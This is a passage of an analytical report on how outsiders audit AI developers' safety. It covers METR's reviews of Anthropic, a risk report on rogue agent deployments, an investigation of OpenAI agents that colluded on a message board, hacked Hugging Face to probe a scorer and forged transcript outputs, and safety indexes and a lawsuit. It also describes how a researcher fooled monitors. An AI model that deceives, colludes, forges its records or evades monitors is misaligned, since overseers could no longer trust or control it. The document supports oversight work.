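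In March, METR also began to label objections that it had dropped because of something Anthropic told it in private. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was less inclined than earlier models to refuse safety research, and METR thought the cause needed more analysis. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic gave it some information about the cause. The public learned that this information had satisfied METR, but not what it was. Labeling the objection is better than dropping it silently, but readers who don't want to rely on Anthropic's word now have to rely on METR's judgment instead.

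Anthropic privately told METR that one set of experiments had methodological problems, and that the model's true score on a worrying ability was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

### Sixteen employees as evidence about a model

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were scoring so high on most of its autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to argue that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and according to Anthropic, none of the 16 believed it could.

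Five of the 16 had first answered differently. Three had thought it likely, and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic messaged these five directly and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR criticised this as selective, because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other eleven may also have misunderstood the question, in the opposite direction, without anyone finding out.

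Anthropic had treated one employee's missing reply as a "no", and METR repeated the mistake. In March, METR criticised the follow-ups but still passed on Anthropic's incorrect summary that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones. Anthropic did not tell METR until the May review that one of the five had never directly answered the question as intended.

Even if the 16 answers had been counted correctly, they would have proved little, because the lowest probability people could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 1% would have produced the same result as sixteen who each put it at 45%. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

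METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. The title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter tier in Anthropic's safety framework, and staff read in the opening line that their answers would be a main input in ruling that tier in or out. The heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR's own randomised trials of how AI tools affect programmers' productivity had also left it sceptical that people can judge AI's effect on their own work.

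METR could check only some of this. It had the list of questions, where it found the coarse options and the leading wording. It also compared Anthropic's public summary with the details it received privately and found them generally consistent, apart from the points it asked Anthropic to correct. But it received only summaries of the follow-ups with the five employees. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the employees, but it warned that it was relying on those summaries alone.

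METR does not report speaking to any of the 16 itself. As far as its account shows, no outsider heard why two Anthropic employees had first thought the model could already do a junior colleague's job, or what they thought that job involved. METR would probably have learned more from an hour with those five than from another fifty survey responses.

### Why METR kept agreeing

All five reviews accept that the risk was low, but METR relied partly on evidence from outside the reports, so this agreement is a weaker endorsement of them. In March it wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The May review also relied on outside evidence.

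Public experience with a model is good evidence, but it comes only after release, so it can't inform the decision to release. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers unreleased models, for which this evidence doesn't exist, so a reviewer has to rely much more on what the developer shares.

METR had far more information in November, and its disagreement with Anthropic was more specific. It considered it plausible that the models covered by the report, as they stood on 15 July, had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than the review, writing that, from her reading, the models seemed to have crossed it already. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts METR's longer study of the company, in which METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had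 between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

Better access probably helped METR reach this view, but the models had also changed, from Opus 4.6 in the May review to newer models in the November review. METR might therefore have raised the same doubt with less evidence. The timing is more troubling, because an early warning is supposed to give people time to prepare, and METR published its doubt sixteen weeks after the date in question.

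Readers also can't fully check the doubt, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, according to METR as quoted by thezvi. METR secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the other three 2026 reviews, but it allowed all three to be published. It had also let METR announce that the March and May reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if either had not been published.

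### The developer writes the argument

In each of these reviews, Anthropic decided how to divide the risk into claims and which evidence to offer for each, and METR responded. METR distinguished its work on the pilot from a broader assessment, in which outsiders would build their own case for how risky a model is. It also said that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on good faith, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Company-wide audits, such as METR's Frontier Risk Report, have a wider scope than these reviews.

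All five reviews also concern the same developer. The nearest equivalent for another company in METR's list of posts, *Updates*, is a 2025 review of the methods OpenAI used in safety experiments on its gpt-oss models. The pilot was voluntary, and a developer with more to hide might share less or choose a more lenient reviewer.

A good reviewer can still notice what a developer has left out. In March, METR pointed out that Anthropic's new argument omitted the pilot report's premise that no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. In May, METR objected that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of AI research. AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction, and this might be dangerous too. METR could find the first gap by comparing two documents and the second by thinking through the threat.

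Gaps in a company's daily practice are much harder to find this way. None of the sixteen claims that METR graded in the pilot was about what people at Anthropic would do with a bad result, though parts of the argument depended on how they behaved. For example, Anthropic relied partly on not having found any concerning incidents, and METR recommended that it put more effort into collecting and documenting such incidents. An empty incident file is reassuring only if engineers report the odd things a model does instead of just restarting the run, and a reviewer who has only the file can't tell whether they do.

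## What have company-wide audits and incident investigations shown?

An auditor who writes the risk argument doesn't have to accept the developer's choice of claims. The main example so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR has also investigated what OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident, and in September it agreed to investigate similar incidents at Anthropic.

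### Why METR assessed companies instead of models

Most outside testing happens shortly before a company releases a model. By then the company's staff may have used the model for months, often with wider permissions than any customer gets, and some models are never released to the public. METR therefore assessed each company over a fixed period, regardless of what it was releasing, using a process designed to be repeated. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this looks much more promising for risks from misalignment than assessing one model at its public launch. METR also needed to look beyond the model because whether an agent can operate outside the company's control depends not only on the agent but also on who monitors it, which systems it can reach and how quickly someone responds to an alarm.

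Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved the non-public details that METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. The companies got a copy a week before publication and could comment on it, but had no right to approve it.

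METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They lacked the means to make one highly robust against a company's efforts to find it and shut it down, but METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The evidence on means came from information from the companies about their use of agents, from six benchmarks, and from eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

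To assess motive, METR collected incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the total as 44. The incidents came from public documents, METR's own tests, and private reports from companies. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

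The privately reported incidents are only those that somebody at a company noticed, recorded and passed on. The total is therefore a minimum, and a company with diligent staff might report more incidents than one where nobody keeps track.

The most direct evidence on opportunity came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought that current models would find this very hard because they have to reason in writing. Monitors that could read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR probably learned more about the monitors from this exercise than it would have from any description of them. An Anthropic employee had started the collaboration, separately from the risk assessment.

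METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic had given METR a wrong answer to a closely related question the year before, so it would help to know whom each company asked before making its statement.

### What METR's concessions mean for readers

METR says this pilot gave it more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had, but was not designed to provide robust accountability. It listed the concessions it made, each of which limits what a reader can infer.

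Until it approved its own non-public information for release, any company could withdraw without METR telling the public. By then METR had written that company's private report, so in principle a company could read the findings about itself and then withdraw. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth dropped out, and a developer's absence from the list doesn't show that it refused to take part. If a company with worse results did leave, the published findings make the industry look better than it is. The conclusion is still informative about four of the largest developers, but readers can't assume it holds for the rest.

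Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR flagged these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it had a "relatively high bar" for contesting a redaction. It acknowledged that "interesting pieces of color" supporting its key claims had been removed at companies' request without a note in the text. Where there is no flag, readers can infer only that METR, which had seen any missing material, thought its conclusions held without it.

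That is enough for a reader who only wants to know about rogue deployments, but less useful to one who wants to know how a company runs its safety work, because a risk assessor might treat an anecdote about a team's habits as incidental detail. By its November review of Anthropic's risk report, METR had the right to flag any redaction. In its brief listing of its October 2026 review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR does not state what OpenAI could redact.

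METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. Criticism that was either well supported or relevant to the main question should have stayed in. But if a METR researcher got the impression that managers at one company didn't welcome bad news, METR might well have left that out, because it would be hard to prove and only indirectly connected to rogue agents. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about a company's management from a lack of criticism of it in the report.

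METR also tried not to invite salient comparisons of the four companies' capabilities or safety. Readers therefore can't rank the companies, but they shouldn't assume the four are alike. METR found that monitoring systems varied in quality, but outsiders can't easily act on that finding without knowing whose system was weak. For example, a regulator with enough inspectors for only one company would get little help in deciding which to inspect.

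METR said that its dependence on good relationships with companies affected the design of the pilot and smaller judgment calls. It stands by its conclusions. Most of the concessions favored the companies, so the evidence METR saw was probably somewhat less flattering to them than what it published.

### Six days at OpenAI

After an incident, a developer can hardly deny the problem, but it can still decide which part outsiders can study.

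In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to isolate them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other on a server OpenAI used to distribute software packages. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

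Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee contracted to METR investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back for two more days on two occasions in August. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

The extra days greatly changed the findings. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they asked for more, they received about 200 others and the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

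On the second visit, METR's investigators took a random sample of messages and tried to find the agents that had written them. They identified the agent behind only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did the same with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and collected about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. When the investigators drew 100 new messages at random, they could trace 99 of them, at least probably, to an agent in the enlarged set. Few outside auditors have shown how much of the evidence they were missing, and METR could do so only because OpenAI gave it the whole message board.

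On the third visit, METR learned that agents had tampered with their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had forged all or part of a command's output. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but METR would not have known that some of its records contained forgeries if the investigation had ended after two days. METR also mistook "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects before learning that it was an agent's name.

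The investigation corrected the public account of why the attack happened. In July, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had got by a forbidden route. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

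### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Three people couldn't read 1,300 of them in six days, so METR gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model also used by about 5% of the agents in the attack.

These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the humans did not have time to take in much of the output from several of the searches. The mistakes the humans caught included one agent missing a large amount of data while making a chart and another reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that it missed other errors, and it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in some of its analysis.

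The analysis agents also adopted insiders' framing without checking it, a fault familiar from the study of human organisations. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a bland, harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent review the case, and that agent replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted insiders' framing in this way, and warned that its anecdotes might present an overly charitable picture.

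METR also says, reasonably, that it could not have done a similar investigation in the time without AI help. But a developer that supplies the records, sets the deadline and provides the only practical tool for reading them has a lot of influence over the result, even if it does nothing wrong. OpenAI seems to have been forthcoming. It raised METR's rate limit for its models tenfold over the three visits, and it repeated one of METR's checks at a larger scale even though the result showed how much METR had been missing.

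### What the investigators could say about causes and people

METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. Six concerned the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The benchmark clearly gave agents a reason to look for another way to pass, because its creators estimate that some 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into by the permitted route. OpenAI had also started huge numbers of agents at once and given some of them enough computing budget to run for days. This explains the agents' situation, but not why these models organised a mass effort to cheat when they could have reported that the task was broken.

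To find out, METR would have needed to examine how OpenAI trained the agents, which was out of scope. About 95% of them were copies of an unreleased research model that METR could not use. OpenAI had deactivated the model and said its own researchers had no access to it either. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the model.

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the datasets. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they followed instructions from strangers on a message board. METR could not follow up this promising lead because training was out of scope. Several researchers also said that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. An outsider who saw only the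 July transcripts could easily have thought this behaviour was new.

METR had even less scope to examine people's decisions. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage on the package server. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day and paused some evaluations. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the server, and on 7 July it approved a restart. By the following afternoon, agents were messaging each other again.

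An investigator interested in safety practice would want to ask whoever approved that restart whether they knew that agents had been using message boards for weeks, and whether anyone had asked for a longer pause. Everyone involved may have thought the fix was sound, in which case it would be unfair to judge the decision by what happened next. Or someone may have had doubts and kept quiet because a large experiment was waiting. The dates are consistent with both explanations. METR's seven questions did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how it handled the incident, and METR did not set out to confirm OpenAI's published account.

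METR could describe the agreement's scope and terms in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published report to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also edited the text for emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It said it knew that a difficult experience might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgment calls but not its substantive conclusions.

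### How this compares with METR's own outline

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published an outline of what such an investigation needs. The table compares The Decoder's summary of the outline with what METR says it has at OpenAI.

| METR's outline | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
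| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Training out of scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data, for a deeper study | Training out of scope |
| A judgment on whether the developer's planned fixes address the causes | Out of scope |
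| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site in under three weeks |

METR had suggested in its outline that narrower first investigations could give the public basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation did that well, but no fuller investigation by outsiders has followed in public.

Staff interviews are one of the few items that METR largely got. However, the outline's central questions are about what drove the agents and how training produced those motives. Staff who answer these are expert witnesses about a model. Even an investigator who got everything on METR's list could finish without asking anybody why the company restarted the evaluations on 7 July, unless the answer bore on the causes of the agents' behaviour. METR's list does include which safeguards were active, but that doesn't show whether the people responsible for them regarded them as a nuisance.

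### The investigation of Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's incidents also happened during security tests. According to Anthropic, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the real internet. In the fourth case, one of Anthropic's models broke into another organisation's system. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* dates this to January, and Anthropic apparently did not notice until August, about seven months later.

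At the end of August, Anthropic was still planning a review with METR. On 9 September it announced a signed agreement for eight weeks of work, which the two can extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which OpenAI's terms mostly did not allow. It may also speak to Anthropic's employees, who have permission to share confidential information with it. That permission removes one reason employees hold back from reviewers, but some may still be afraid to speak.

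Access to staff could matter more here than it did at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents both to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. Transcripts are good evidence about the models but much poorer evidence about the security failure, so METR would have to ask staff how the misconfiguration came about, whose job it was to check the connection, and whether people who ran the tests had seen odd results and explained them away.

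It isn't clear whether METR has done so. The eight weeks after the announcement ended on 4 November, and METR's list of updates up to 5 November contains no report on the incidents. That is weak evidence of delay, because the list also omits the Hugging Face report, and the two sides may have extended the agreement.

METR published its longer study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work in which it interviewed staff and ran informal polls on Slack. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Measured by benchmark scores, however, Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before October 2025.

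These figures measure different things, so the employees may not have been wrong. Someone can write code 12 times faster and still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. But an auditor with only the interviews could have overestimated how much faster the company was moving, and the scores alone would not have shown how dramatic the change felt to employees.

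## How do outsiders describe and interpret a developer's safety context?

Unlike METR, most outsiders never get inside a developer, so they describe it from published policies, company filings, news reports and whatever the company chooses to tell them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written promises of twelve developers for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In July 2026, reviewers graded the practices of nine developers for the *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went furthest in November, when he sued OpenAI and blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's culture.

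### What outsiders can see

Outsiders describing a developer's organisational context mostly cover six topics, and on each they mix facts anyone can check with guesses about what happens inside the organisation.

| Part of the context | What outsiders can observe | What they have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Formal structure | Who may stop a release, according to the safety framework | Whether that person would do it |
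| Resources | Published safety research; the existence of a safety team | Whether the team has enough people, time and computing power |
| Incentives | Ownership; the company's legal form | What happens to someone who delays a launch |
| Competitive pressure | Release dates; clauses that relax a promise if rivals press on | Whether a rival's launch cut a particular test short |
| Reporting channels | Published whistleblowing policies and hotlines | Whether employees trust them |
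| Past conduct | Releases, known incidents, dismissals, lawsuits | Why people acted as they did, and what never became public |

Even observable facts can be hard to get. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could tell that OpenAI's leaders may override its Safety Advisory Group, but they could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the institute looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, but a developer could assess those risks well and still protect its own models poorly.

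According to the institute, xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation (a company with a legal duty to the public as well as to shareholders) in May 2024 but was still claiming that status in court a year later, even though a company's legal form should be easy to look up.

Outsiders mostly have to infer competitive pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approach certain risk thresholds, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anyone can compare the old wording with the new, but it is harder to know whether a company gave in to pressure or came to think that pausing alone would do no good.

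### Scoring the safety frameworks

METR has compared the frameworks without scoring them. Stelling and colleagues score each one against 65 criteria, drawn from earlier work that adapts risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. They group the criteria under four headings. Risk identification covers how a developer finds dangers. Risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements trigger action. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who provides oversight.

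For each criterion, a framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A zero means the subject is absent from the framework, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The criteria have different weights within each heading, but the four headings count equally. One researcher first scored three headings and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team published a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a developer that considers a score unfair can dispute the specific reasoning.

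| | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

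The bottom row shows a hypothetical developer that adopted the best commitment any company had made on each criterion. It would score only 51%, but that is nearly three times the median. Governance has the widest gap between common and best practice. Only Anthropic documents anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero for internal audit.

These scores are for documents, and Stelling and colleagues are clear that a developer's conduct may be better or worse. A developer may do more than it writes down. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so its lawyers have good reason to keep specific promises out. A developer may also do less, as when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits), although xAI had committed in its framework to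 share evaluation results.

The scoring also gives companies credit for having a process, even a bad one. For example, a company gets credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is so high that no model would reach it in time. Scores can also become outdated when companies revise their documents. Anthropic's 34% is for a May 2025 version that it replaced in February 2026.

A careful company with a two-page policy could easily score below a careless one with a better-written policy. The scores are still useful for the narrower purpose of finding out what a developer has committed to and whether anyone could tell if it broke those commitments. Nearly all developers do badly on this. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks may work better for companies' own risk management than for holding them to account.

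### The AI Safety Index

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's assessment covers much more than frameworks, with 37 indicators in six domains, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblowing. Institute staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, mainly from companies' publications, research papers, benchmark results and the press. They also emailed each company a 35-question survey.

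Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F. Each expert graded only the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall score. Readers can inspect the evidence, but they can't tell how much any one fact counted because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

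Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. OpenAI got 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on its plans for existential safety, meaning the control of future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned the survey, though Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing part. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and for the first time xAI did not submit answers. The survey has 16 questions on whistleblowing, including whom the policy protects and whether any employment contract could deter people from disclosing a risk. The other questions are mainly about external testing, companies' internal use of models, and safety teams. Most questions are multiple choice, and each company answers as an organization.

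A survey like this can reveal facts that outsiders would otherwise miss. For example, OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, which matters a great deal if the danger starts inside the company. Google has no public whistleblowing policy like those Anthropic and OpenAI have published, but it scored 5.6 out of 10 for the quality of its policy, largely because of its survey answers, while Anthropic scored 5.7. The institute cannot verify the answers and says it must assume that companies tell the truth.

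In its analysis of whistleblowing policies, the institute gave zero when it found no information, so a company with a good but secret policy scores the same as one with none. Secrecy also makes changes between editions harder to interpret. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition where it stopped answering the institute's questions. Its silence probably explains only part of the drop, since the institute reused xAI's earlier answers on whistleblowing and the reviewers had many other criticisms of the company.

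The "reporting culture" indicator comes closest to measuring what staff think. It is meant to assess whether employees feel they can safely raise concerns. As an example of good practice, the institute suggests an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree they can do so without fear. The evidence it lists for the nine companies includes no such survey and consists mostly of press reports about dismissals, lawsuits and gagging clauses.

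The institute found no reports of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and the reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this. The absence of reports may only mean that no journalist has investigated. The institute concedes that its methods may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to measure.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

Bonta filed his suit in San Francisco on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. According to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026), he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

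The Hugging Face attack is the main event in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office calls it one of at least 80 cyber incidents and says that OpenAI's agents also got into government databases of health information without permission, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. In the same announcement, Bonta described the attack as the predictable result of a culture of putting growth before safety. By the following Sunday, he had written that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public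 safety*.

No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published, and said it would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office. The two sides also disagree about how well OpenAI has cooperated. In the complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, the state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

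### Choosing what to count

Outsiders who describe a company have to decide which facts to include and how much weight to give each one. In the framework study, Anthropic scores one point higher than OpenAI overall because of its lead in governance. If governance were left out, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. If risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta. None of these weightings is obviously wrong, so small differences in rank are not very reliable. Large differences depend less on the weights. Cohere scored below Anthropic under all four headings, so no weighting of them could put it ahead.

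Some of the Future of Life Institute's categories are more contentious. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this is safe. A developer could run an excellent safety programme and still reject such a ban.

The evidence on Google DeepMind's reporting culture includes the case of a Google sales employee who said she suffered retaliation for reporting a manager. A judge dismissed all her claims. The case might have affected how safe others at Google felt about complaining, but it is poor evidence of whether a DeepMind researcher could object to a launch.

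California's count of incidents has a similar weakness. The Vanguard USA's list of alleged targets ranges from informational websites to health databases. Eighty incidents would be alarming if most resembled the Hugging Face attack, but less so if most involved agents probing public web pages.

### Choosing a comparison

Stelling and colleagues measured the frameworks against an ideal drawn from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, so a score of 34% is less bad than it sounds. They say low scores may be natural in such a young field. The benchmark may also require things nobody yet knows how to do. On risk analysis, even a hypothetical developer with every company's best commitments scores only 28%.

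Comparing developers with one another avoids this problem, but it can make the least bad company look good. The Future of Life Institute tries to prevent this by telling its reviewers to grade against absolute standards. Comparison can also favour companies that know the marking scheme. G42, a less prominent developer, came third in the framework study with 24%, and SaferAI had contributed to writing G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. It doesn't necessarily mean they were lenient, since a company advised by people who care about certain practices will probably write those practices down.

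Outsiders can also judge a developer by its own promises. Bonta does this when he compares OpenAI's assurances about strict controls with what its agents did. This may be the fairest test, because the company chose the standard, but it is hardest on companies that promise the most. Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, so outsiders can't fault it for breaking one.

OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit also depends on a comparison. If every major lab has the same problem, OpenAI's culture is a less convincing explanation for it. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude broke into outside systems, which partly supports OpenAI's argument. But comparing four with 80 isn't useful without knowing whether the companies counted the same kind of event, how many tests each ran, and how hard each looked.

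### Moving from acts to motives

The riskiest step for outsiders is explaining people's motives. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, and gave sexual discrimination as the reason. The dismissal, the opposition and the stated reason are all on record. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute cited the case as a sign that OpenAI's record doesn't match its whistleblowing policy. They may be right, but the public evidence can't establish why OpenAI dismissed the executive.

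An incident is good evidence of a bad culture only if it would have been much less likely in a good one. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or to put growth first. Suppose also that a growth-first developer has a 90% chance of a serious escape by its agents in a given year, and a careful one, working with the same unpredictable models, has a 60% chance. If a serious escape happens that year, the outsider should raise the probability that the developer puts growth first from 50% to 60%, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

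These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Bonta thinks a careful company would have been far less likely to have such an attack, while OpenAI suggests it could have happened to any company. Eighty incidents are stronger evidence than one, but not eighty times as strong, because many may share a cause, such as one badly isolated test environment.

A record of managers overruling a clear warning would be much better evidence. If the chance of finding one were 60% at a growth-first company and 10% at a careful one, an outsider's confidence that the company puts growth first should rise from 50% to about 86%. The message boards that OpenAI's researchers described to METR, which predated the July restart by weeks, support the claim that the attack was foreseeable. But they count as an overruled warning only if whoever approved the restart knew about them. Otherwise, one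 team may have failed to talk to another, which can happen at a company that cares a great deal about safety.

"Culture" is also a tempting explanation because it can always be made to fit the incidents. An outsider can infer a reckless culture from a set of incidents and then use that culture to explain the same incidents. To avoid this circular reasoning, the outsider needs separate evidence of the culture, such as budgets, promotions, internal messages or testimony from staff.

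### The case for outsiders' categories

Despite these problems, an outsider's categories make companies easier to compare than staff's own descriptions do. Employees at each developer would describe their work in their own vocabulary, and few of them know how other developers work. Regulators, investors and people choosing where to work all have to compare companies. METR, which depends on developers for access, tried not to invite comparisons in its report on four of them. The Future of Life Institute deliberately compares companies, hoping that bad grades will embarrass them into improving. The grades do get press attention, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the July edition and named the companies that had not answered the survey. But Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may respond by making impressive promises mainly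 for the sake of its reputation.

Outsiders can also describe a developer's safety context without its cooperation. A company can end an interview study by refusing to take part, but outsiders can still read its framework. Four of the nine companies in the Index ignored the survey and still received grades. If auditors described only the companies that let them talk to staff, they would leave out the most secretive developers.

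Outsiders can learn quite a lot about a developer by reading its public documents in order. xAI's draft framework included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and in August it published a final framework without the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues could report this sequence without speaking to anyone at xAI, but they could not report why xAI removed the thresholds. An employee who was there might have an innocent explanation, but it would have to account for a change that outsiders had already established.

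## Must auditors learn how staff understand their own situation?

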